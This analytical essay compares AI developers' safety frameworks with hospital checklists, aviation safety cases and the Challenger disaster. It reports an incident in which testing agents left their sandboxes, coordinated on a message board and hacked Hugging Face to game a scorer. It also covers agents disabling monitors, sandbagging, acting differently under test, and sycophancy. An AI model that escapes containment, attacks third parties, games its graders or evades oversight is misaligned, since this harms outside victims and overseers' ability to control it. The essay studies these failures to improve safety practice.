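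The original study probably also overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and Urbach and colleagues point out that it reported deaths falling by half, which is more than earlier research suggested even perfect care could achieve. A later review of 25 studies, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, found mixed results. Most likely, the checklist helps less than the original study suggested, and how much it helps depends on how well a hospital introduces it.

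### What the adherence score missed

Haynes and colleagues also recorded whether staff carried out six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges after an operation. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. If the steps explain the benefit, the hospitals that improved most on them should have had the largest falls in complications, but two of the eight hospitals do not fit this pattern.

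At one hospital in a rich country, staff already completed all six steps for 94% of patients, and that rate hardly changed. Complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new conversations may have helped, or staff may have been more careful because they knew they were being studied.

At a hospital in a poorer country, no patient received all six steps either before or after the checklist was introduced. Yet complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, the largest drop in the study. Before the checklist, staff never confirmed the patient's identity aloud or completed a sponge count. Afterwards they did both for most patients. The share of patients who got their antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But staff recorded no proper airway checks after the checklist was introduced, so the share of patients who received all six steps stayed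 at zero and didn't reflect the improvements in care.

### Michigan's infections, and England's

Patients in intensive care often have a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood through it and cause infections that are sometimes fatal. In October 2003, hospitals in Michigan launched a programme called Keystone to get staff to follow five practices: washing their hands, cleaning the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, avoiding the vein in the groin if possible, and removing lines that patients no longer needed.

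*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) followed 103 intensive care units. The average number of infections per 1,000 days of catheter use fell from 7.7 to 1.4 within 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The study had no control group, and 48 units supplied no figures from before the intervention, though the 53 units with continuous data had similar results. Later research with comparison groups suggested that the effect was probably real.

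The programme included much more than the simple checklist that people often credit for its success. A doctor and a nurse led the work in each unit, joined a conference call every two weeks, and met their counterparts from across the state twice a year. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. Infection specialists counted the cases, and each unit regularly saw its own results. The organisers also wrote to hospital chief executives asking them to stock chlorhexidine, which only 19% of the hospitals had been including in their central-line kits. Six weeks later, 64% kept it on the carts that staff used for inserting lines. Without that letter, many nurses could not have followed the second practice on the checklist.

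England tried to repeat the programme in more than 200 intensive care units between 2009 and 2011, in a project called Matching Michigan. By one measure it matched Michigan's result, since adult units finished with 1.48 infections per 1,000 days, about 60% fewer than at the start.

However, the English units joined in four groups at different times, so researchers could compare units taking part with those still waiting. Infections fell just as fast in the waiting units. Infections caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell just as fast. *Matching Michigan*, the programme's own evaluation, concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. In a simple before-and-after study, like the one in Michigan, the whole 60% improvement would have looked like the programme's effect. But the waiting units may have started improving because they knew the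 programme was coming, so the evaluation could have underestimated its effect.

### Inside the English units

While the programme was running, Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) studied what staff were doing with it. For *Explaining Matching Michigan*, they spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 doctors and nurses. Staff in one participating unit said the programme had transformed their work, staff in five said it had strengthened what they were already doing, and staff in the other 11 gave it little credit.

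The transformed unit had tried to reduce infections before and had mostly failed. When staff began collecting data, they discovered that their infection rate was high, and this shocked them into action. A young senior doctor built a team of doctors and nurses and had a confident nurse watch each insertion and interrupt if anyone made a mistake. The rule applied to senior doctors too, and they made sure junior staff saw that it did. The unit's infection rate fell to zero.

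Many staff in the 11 low-impact units thought they had already solved the problem. The government had promoted nearly the same practices since 2007, and one doctor said the only new thing was wearing a hat. In one unit, someone crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Some units dismissed high infection rates as bad data, while others took low rates as proof that they had nothing to fix, although their counts were not always accurate enough to show this.

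Old hierarchies also survived. One junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because a particular senior doctor wanted it done that way. Staff in only eight of the 17 participating units understood that they were supposed to use the checklist during the procedure rather than fill it in afterwards, and only two units always used it that way.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues sorted the units by how much credit staff gave the programme, so "low impact" does not mean that care was poor. Some of the 11 low-impact units had very good practice, and even the two units outside the programme used the recommended procedures. Good practice could come from earlier campaigns, professional pressure or a determined senior doctor. The researchers visited each unit at only one point in time and did not formally audit its practice. One of them, Julian Bion, had also been the programme's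 senior clinical lead.

England copied most of Michigan's written materials but few of the relationships around them. Michigan's teams met repeatedly and compared results, while English teams attended two training events and then never met again. The English organisers stopped holding conference calls because so few people joined. A hospital association and a prestigious university had led the Michigan programme, but a government agency ran the English one, and some staff suspected that it would use their data to shame them.

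### Which parts of a procedure can change?

In implementation research, fidelity means carrying out a procedure as its designers specified, and adaptation means changing it to suit local conditions. In 2008, Joseph Durlak and Emily DuPre reviewed more than 500 studies in health promotion. According to *The Association Between Facilitator Competent Adherence and Outcomes in Parenting Programs*, they found that programmes with higher fidelity tended to have better results.

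This is evidence against treating the details as optional, but it doesn't show that following the procedure closely caused all of the improvement. A well-run organisation with experienced staff is more likely both to follow instructions and to get good results for other reasons. The Dutch hospital's completed checklists are misleading in a similar way.

As *Health At Every Size intervention® under real-world conditions* explains, Durlak and DuPre treated adaptation and fidelity as separate aspects of implementation, alongside others such as how much of a programme people receive and how skilfully staff deliver it. Researchers still disagree about how to balance fidelity and adaptation. *Integrity over fidelity* suggests aiming instead to preserve a programme's "core active ingredients" while fitting the rest to the people who use it.

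The core of the surgical checklist probably includes the pauses and the spoken confirmation. The eight hospitals kept these but translated the checklist where necessary and fitted it into their own routines. Michigan's units all aimed for the same five practices but could decide when to introduce them.

It is hard to know in advance which parts are core. Pronovost and colleagues did not test the parts of their programme separately. Researchers later proposed that it had worked through things like peer pressure and a sense of shared purpose, but nobody had studied the Michigan units closely enough at the time to check. The English organisers kept the parts that were easy to copy and may have left out the most important ones.

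Keeping an unnecessary part of a procedure can also do damage. England's version told staff to wear hats and masks while inserting lines. Some doctors thought the evidence for this was weak, and their irritation made them less willing to cooperate with the rest of the programme.

Nobody has worked out which parts of a frontier safety framework are core. This matters because counting deviations would give equal weight to two of Anthropic's first-year lapses, even though replacing the placeholder tests with better ones may have served the policy's purpose and leaving out basic testing techniques could have defeated it.

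### What AI developers can learn from hospitals

A company's statement that it completed a procedure is weak evidence of what its staff did. Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect compliance with the surgical checklist, but researchers still can't say how often surgical teams had the conversations it calls for. A developer's report that it completed its evaluations leaves similar doubts about how hard the testers tried.

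Senior support probably matters as much in an AI company as it did in the English units, where nurses could correct junior doctors when the senior doctors backed them. Developers may also react to unwelcome results as some of the English units did. A team can blame the test for a worrying result but may not question a reassuring result from an equally poor test.

Incentives at AI companies resemble those in medicine in one respect. Leape observed that a pilot goes down with the plane, whereas the patient bears almost all the consequences of a medical error. Most victims of a catastrophe caused by AI would likewise be people outside the company.

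Hospitals have a big advantage over AI developers because they know that clean hands and disinfected skin prevent infections. Their main problem is getting staff to do these things every time. AI developers have much less evidence that their tests and safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, even if staff carried them out perfectly. There are only about a dozen published frameworks, all different, so nobody can compare how the same framework works at a hundred companies.

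Hospitals can also count their failures. Ontario's figures imply about 1,470 deaths across the two periods, and even that was not enough to settle whether the checklist had a modest benefit. AI safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent events that are extremely rare or have never happened. If twelve developers each went three years without causing a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as about 8% per company per year (with 95% confidence, since 0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05), assuming it was constant and independent across companies.

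A safeguard that has stopped working is hard to notice when its failure causes no visible harm. If a hospital runs out of disinfectant, infections should rise and somebody may investigate. When Anthropic's weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms for about eleven months, no rise in harm alerted the company. That is fortunate, but it also means that Anthropic could not tell from the lack of visible harm whether the filters were on.

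Counting infections took work too. Pronovost and colleagues could do it because Congress had funded a national surveillance system and hospitals employed specialists to identify cases. They noted that nothing similar existed for most other problems in patient safety. Before the English programme began, some leading clinicians insisted that their units were already as good as Michigan's, but they did not know their infection rates when a member of the programme team asked. A senior nurse in one unit that started counting said its rates were "far worse than any of us ever realized".

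AI developers can instead count more common events, such as users getting past a filter or monitoring missing a planted attack. These counts can reveal a broken safeguard before anyone gets hurt, but they don't directly show how much the safeguard reduces the risk of a catastrophe. In the checklist study, the hospital with the largest improvement scored zero on completing all six steps. Haynes and colleagues could not have seen that improvement without also counting complications.

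## Can a developer follow its framework and still fail?

A company can carry out every step of its framework and still cause the kind of harm the framework exists to prevent. This means-ends gap can arise in several ways. The harm may occur at a stage where the rules require no check, or a test may stop measuring what its designers intended. Staff may set a warning aside because their instructions don't cover it, or they may start to treat finishing the paperwork as the goal. An adherence score can be high despite such a failure, or low despite a real improvement.

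### A hacking test that became a real attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. One of its tests, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave the tasks to agents, copies of a model that can use tools and work without supervision. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had just released. Others ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not plan to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

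According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 8 July agents reached the internet and began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal system. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

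The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of the agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had concluded that their own tasks were impossible. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could get a passing score anyway. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but still joined in, although a few refused.

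The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the period they could examine and could redact anything that was not already public, but they reported that no undisclosed redaction affected their conclusions. To analyse more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, they relied heavily on AI models that they called "often-unreliable". They and OpenAI had also agreed to leave out how effective the company's safeguards were. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but the investigators did not examine whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

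### What the framework required during testing

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mainly covers the release of models. During development, it requires tighter security controls for a model with High hacking ability, but it requires full safeguards only for models at the Critical level.

Under the framework, staff should also test models at their most capable settings, with the best available tools, and in a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. This is sensible, because testers can learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have done the task. But staff who follow the framework therefore run a capable model with few restraints at a stage where it requires relatively little protection.

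A rule based on thresholds can fail to prevent harm during testing, because the company runs the test to find out whether it needs stronger safeguards, and the damage may occur before the result arrives. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by requiring extra safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach the Critical level, but this helps only if the forecast is right.

OpenAI had partly anticipated the danger. Its 2025 framework warns that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. The framework therefore prescribes safeguards against misalignment, but it ties them to "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention testing. In May 2026, METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents at several developers in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had escaped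 from sandboxes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Several protections that OpenAI uses in its products, including monitoring of models' written reasoning, did not run on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. It also assumes that the security team would have acted on the alert.

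### The dispute over whether OpenAI followed its rules

Several critics think OpenAI did not follow its framework, but this is unresolved. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought the models appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires OpenAI to halt development. Johnson conceded that the wording left room for argument. One of the two ways a model can qualify as Critical is by producing exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack covered that range.

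OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. Two weeks later, it listed GPT-5.6 Sol among the earlier models it had assessed as High and added that Astra was not involved in the attack. It did not mention the research model, which had done most of the hacking.

The ratings may also have measured the wrong thing, because the Critical threshold describes what "a model" can do, while the attack combined the work of hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a lot of time. A High rating could therefore have been correct for one agent but too low for hundreds working together.

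The critics' other complaint is about the safeguards against misalignment. In the earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that only a model that could work independently over long periods needed them. Johnson told Nolan that this defence no longer worked, because the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly had that ability. OpenAI could still argue that the tests were not a "large-scale internal deployment", since it says only a small number of its staff used the research model. But it had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the framework does not specify whether scale depends on the number of people or agents.

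OpenAI either failed to follow its own framework, as its critics say, or followed rules that were not good enough. California's attorney general has since sued the company over the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), but the lawsuit may not settle what a voluntary framework required.

The argument for a means-ends gap is strongest for OpenAI's decision to run the tests at all. Much of the critics' evidence that the models were Critical comes from the attack itself, so OpenAI did not have it when the tests began. The instruction to halt could have governed what the company did once it had that evidence, but by then the agents had already broken into Hugging Face.

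### Tests that models recognise as tests

ExploitGym was also a worse measure of hacking ability than it appeared. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and the test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. If all 198 were, a model that didn't cheat could score at most 78%. These tasks also led to much of the trouble, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them.

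Agents found a way to produce the correct flags without doing the hacking. They had read that the scorer would also check how they obtained each flag, so they kept looking for other ways to cheat. But OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted the flags and passed, and the company would have recorded cheating as hacking skill. A framework that relies on such a score can lead a company to the wrong conclusion even if staff run the test as planned.

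The agents were thinking about how OpenAI would grade them, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. A model that recognises a test of ability could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and appear less dangerous than it is. On a test of behaviour, a model could act well because it suspects that someone is watching.

There is experimental evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they found that models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, so they could not rule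 out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a company will release a model if it misbehaves in no more than 1% of test scenarios. The model never misbehaves in conversations it treats as possible tests, but it misbehaves in 5% of the others. If it treats 90% of the test scenarios as possible tests, it misbehaves in only 0.5% of all the scenarios and passes. If it treats only 10% of real conversations as possible tests, it misbehaves in 4.5% of all real conversations, nine times the rate in testing.

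The company could also mistake a model that is better at detecting tests for one that behaves better. If the next model suspected a test in 98% of scenarios, its score would fall to 0.1%, apparently a fivefold improvement, even if it behaved no better when it didn't suspect a test. Testers can look separately at the scenarios where a model expressed no suspicion, but a model may suspect a test without writing that down.

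Models do not always behave better when they recognise a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had identified their task as an evaluation, and they attacked partly to satisfy the scorer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, but it learned at least as much from these runs about how far they would go for a good score.

### Warnings that fit no category

A company can also run good tests but give too little weight to other evidence. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive plans, a tendency known as sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

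In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had gone through its usual checks. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The launch process included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the good results against the testers' vague unease. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

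The testers were mainly worried about the model's tone and style, and according to OpenAI nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, so hindsight can give them too much credit. Sycophancy was also not among the severe risks that the Preparedness Framework covers. The case is still useful because safety frameworks rely on the same kind of decision, in which a good score counts in favour of a release and anyone with a doubt has to find evidence for it before the launch date.

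OpenAI had similar trouble with the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes three occasions when staff noticed something was wrong:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an unauthorised message board, and there was internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | The leaders who handled the July incident did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered |
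| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test and its message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Something had gained administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |

The response on 5 July was reasonable for an ordinary security incident. Staff fixed the flaw, revoked the agents' credentials and told the software's maker. But they treated the problem as a software flaw, when it was also a sign of how the agents behaved. After staff restarted the tests, similar agents looked for another flaw and found one within about a day.

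OpenAI already had a written procedure for incidents like this. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, sets out how to decide whether an event is an AI safety incident and how serious it is. The procedure starts once someone has identified a "potential AI safety incident", so it does little good if staff see only a security problem. OpenAI acknowledged that agents' behaviour may "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

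Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI agrees that some of the signals should have led to an earlier response. The signals probably looked less clear at the time, since on-call staff also deal with alerts that turn out to be harmless. But by 5 July the company had three pieces of evidence about the same behaviour, and the people leading the response had not connected them.

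### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers often distinguish between work as imagined, the job as managers and rule-writers picture it, and work as done, the job as people carry it out. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who studies industrial safety, helped popularize the terms. A difference between the two is not necessarily a fault, because instructions are never complete, equipment breaks and deadlines move, and people often get the job done by adapting. That is why workers can protest by "working to rule", or following every instruction exactly, which slows the work down.

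OpenAI's hacking tests were less safe in practice than one might imagine. In the imagined version, each agent worked alone in a sealed environment on a task it could solve. In practice, many agents needed to install software, so OpenAI connected their environments to a shared service that could reach the internet. Some of the tasks probably had no solution, and OpenAI runs so many training tasks that it cannot easily check that each one works as intended. These problems are unsurprising in a large research operation, but a rule that calls for testing in a "secure environment" is based on the imagined version and doesn't account for them.

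Practice can also move further from the written procedure over time. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described organisations as working within three limits. They go out of business if they cross the first, staff have more work than they can bear if they cross the second, and the work becomes unsafe if they cross the third. Managers constantly look for ways to save money and workers look for ways to save effort, and both tend to push the work towards the safety limit.

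People notice the costs and the workload every day, but may not know where the safety limit is until they cross it. Rasmussen thought that defence-in-depth could make this worse. If a system has four protections and one team skips its own, nothing happens, because the other three still work. The team concludes that the shortcut is harmless. Other teams may be concluding the same about the remaining protections, and none of them can see how many still work.

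In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes a related process behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had first seen damage to a ring in 1981, although the design assumed there would be none. They analysed it, concluded that there was enough safety margin, and kept flying. When more damage appeared on later flights, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

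Vaughan found that NASA's managers had largely followed the safety rules, including the formal reviews before each flight, although many people had assumed that they broke the rules to keep to the launch schedule. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the weather was too cold for the rings. They could not prove it with the kind of data that NASA normally required, and their own managers overruled them. Like OpenAI's testers in 2025, the engineers had a concern that did not count as proper evidence.

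Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an AI developer is drifting or learning. A company that relaxes a threshold may have learned that the threshold was too cautious, or it may have become used to a danger that has not yet caused harm. One possible sign of drift is that staff justify each exception by comparing it with the previous one instead of the original standard. OpenAI's decision to let a test continue on 27 June could be an early step of this kind, but a few weeks is too short a period to establish a pattern.

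### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe inside the aircraft. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

Haddon-Cave devoted much of his report to the aircraft's safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The Ministry of Defence had ordered one for the Nimrod a few years before the fire. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of it, a project team at the ministry managed the work, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that competent work would have found the danger from the hot pipe,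 which had been part of the design for decades, and prevented the accident.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years. If everyone already believes the conclusion, writing the safety case becomes an exercise in collecting documents that support it. BAE Systems presented the work as finished with about 40% of the hazards left open and about 30% unclassified, and the project team and QinetiQ still accepted it. He called the result a "tickbox" exercise and warned of a culture of "paper safety".

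The formal requirement for the Nimrod was to produce a safety case, and the organisations produced one that the responsible people approved. The document may even have made the aircraft more dangerous, because it gave people a reason to stop looking for hazards. The Nimrod is an imperfect example of following a rule faithfully, though, because practice also fell short of policy: much of the work was careless and some of it was unfinished.

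AI developers' risk reports could go wrong in the same way. The people who write them work for a company that wants to release the model, and they often start out believing the risk is low because earlier models caused no catastrophe. Anthropic's first risk report, for example, overlooked the contractor platforms where the company's weapons filters were off. This does not prove that the writers were only trying to confirm what they believed, but someone who expects a low risk has less reason to ask which platforms are missing from the analysis.

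### Would better rules have prevented these failures?

Defenders of safety frameworks can reply that failures like these call for better rules, not fewer. This is largely right for the Hugging Face attack, because the framework didn't cover testing well enough and OpenAI could fill that gap once it noticed it. OpenAI now requires monitoring of every evaluation and reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The company estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

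OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. On 27 June the test kept running because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. The new rule makes a pause the default, which is probably more important than the extra monitoring. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

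These rules would probably have stopped the July attack, but they depend on monitors that agents may be able to attack too. According to Boone's account of the California lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Better rules help less when models can recognise tests, because no rule can require a measurement that nobody knows how to make. Under OpenAI's framework, staff should respond to sandbagging by either finding a testing method that overcomes it or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. This is a good rule for ability, because a company can respond to doubt by adding safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. It is harder to apply to behaviour. A company that assumed the worst about every model that might be acting well for the testers might never release one, so somebody still has to decide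 how much doubt is acceptable.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when it could not measure them precisely and other results looked good. The new tests should catch the same problem if it returns. The second promise could also catch new problems, but it gives staff more discretion because they have to decide which concerns are serious enough. That promise was about launches, whereas the warnings in the summer of 2026 came from training and testing, when there was no launch to block.

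More documentation could have made matters worse with the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave wanted better rules that produced less paperwork. He recommended calling safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers rather than reassurance. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and written mainly by the people who operated the equipment.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would add a check on training, where the 2025 framework required little for models below the Critical level. Staff would also regularly have to argue in writing that their company's most important projects were safe to continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous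 as those in aviation or nuclear power. Even in aviation, safety cases can fail, as the Nimrod's did after an independent adviser had approved it.

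## Do safeguards hold when a model moves to a new setting?

Like the writers of a safety case, a developer that judges a model safe enough to release has particular uses in mind, but customers can start using it in new ways within minutes. A company might connect it to its payroll system, or a programmer might use it through a service that lacks some of the usual protections.

A finding that a model is safe enough applies to a particular combination of the model, its safeguards, its tools and permissions, the people using it and the organisation around them. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of whether the company's models could plan and run a political influence campaign on their own. With safeguards and training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without the safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the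 tasks, so any claim about whether Opus 4.7 would run such a campaign needs to specify which safeguards are in place.

An average block rate can hide a gap in a filter's coverage. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests on nine of the ten routes by which people can reach a model, and doesn't run on the tenth. If requests are spread evenly across the routes, it stops about 85% of them. But someone determined to get a dangerous answer can look for the unfiltered route. Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the weapons filters were off, were such a route.

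### Can safety belong to a model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best-known case against treating safety as something a model has. It compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. One of its examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a harmful link or attachment. The text may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write normal ones too. The recipient's email provider can scan the attachment, so it is a better place for the defence.

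This works well when the same text is harmless in one setting and harmful in another, and when someone can still stop the harm later. It works less well for biological weapons, because nothing like a spam filter can stop a virus that someone has already released, and a model that can help make one has that ability wherever it runs. The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts several of the original points but argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

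In a safety framework, a capability threshold mostly describes the model, although better tools can raise what it can do. The judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable applies to the model in a particular setup, because it depends on safeguards that may be present in one place and absent in another.

Developers can train some limits into a model so that they remain when it moves to a new setting. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports that Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5.2. A spokesperson said the company limited some of the model's AI research skills during training, including "kernel work" (writing the low-level code that runs on AI chips), and does not degrade answers about AI research when it serves the model to users. Unlike the contractor filters, a trained-in limit can't be left off by mistake. But it also affects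 people with good reasons for their work, some of whom accused Claude of sabotaging that work.

### Six settings

The table below lists common settings and the protections that can be missing from each. Responsibility here means being in a position to notice the gap and act on it, though the law may divide responsibility differently.

| Setting | What can be missing | Who then has to act |
|---|---|---|
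| Consumer product | Web search, if it is turned off | The developer |
| Developer interface | The consumer product's standing instructions and notices | The business or programmer building on the model |
| Business customer | Filters lifted for trusted customers; limits on tools and passwords | The customer, within the developer's terms |
| Internal use | Filters meant for the public; outside scrutiny | The developer |
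| Testing | Filters, refusals and the product's monitoring | Whoever runs the test, and whoever built it |
| Openly released weights | Everything outside the model, and trained-in refusals once someone removes them | Whoever modifies or runs the copy |

A consumer chatbot usually has the most protection. On Claude.ai, Anthropic adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and shows a banner linking to reliable voting information when people ask how to vote. Businesses and programmers more often use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. An app built this way still benefits from the model's training, and the model's developer may still screen for misuse. But the app doesn't get Claude.ai's banner or system prompt, and its makers may not realise that they need to write their own.

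Business customers also decide what a model can access. A model that drafts letters for a bank can embarrass it, but the same model could do much more damage with permission to move money. Sometimes the developer removes protections on purpose. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation, through a programme for defensive security work called Project Glasswing. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it comes without the safety classifiers built into its general-release counterpart, Fable 5. This presumably refers to the hacking classifiers, since Mythos 5 does block many biology requests. Removing them is reasonable because people who defend software have to do many of the things that a filter against hackers would stop. The customer then has to make sure that only those people use the model.

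A developer's staff and agents may use a model for weeks before the public sees it, with access to code and research that no customer would get. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic has added a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before agents running on it work more widely inside the company. A review that short could miss the model's worst behaviour if it is rare.

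When a model's weights are openly released, anyone can download the model, change it, and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released an open model called GLM-5.3. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that by the end of that month Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup that advertises AI that "doesn't say no", was offering a version without many of the usual safeguards. Z.ai can fix the next version of its model but can't recall copies of this one. For open weights, a model's dangerous abilities therefore matter more than its safeguards, because only the abilities are sure to remain.

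### Chatbots before the midterms

Most safety frameworks cover severe risks and leave out wrong voting information, but these errors are common enough to measure, unlike catastrophes. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) described a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

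Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible in principle. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that the company made a similar point in 2024, saying that its election safeguards would come to the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the developer version later. But if the web version really did about as badly, the lack of safeguards in the developer version can't explain much of the error rate. Either the safeguards were not fully working on the web version, or they do little to prevent this kind of mistake.

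The second possibility seems more likely, given what the safeguards do. The banner directs voters to a better source but doesn't change Claude's answer, so a tester who grades only the text would see no improvement, even though a voter might be better off. Web search should help more, and Anthropic had tested whether its models used it. When asked about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. In a separate test of 600 requests, half harmful and half legitimate, the two models responded appropriately at least 99.8% of the time. Neither test measured whether the models' answers about voting were correct, so a model could do well on both and still give someone the wrong registration deadline.

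Web search doesn't help a chatbot if the page it finds is wrong. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. Across more than 3,000 guides, it found frequent errors, often because the chatbots had cited inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. ChatGPT listed a nonexistent Senate race in Missouri. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for partners to supply trusted election information, but this did not prevent these mistakes.

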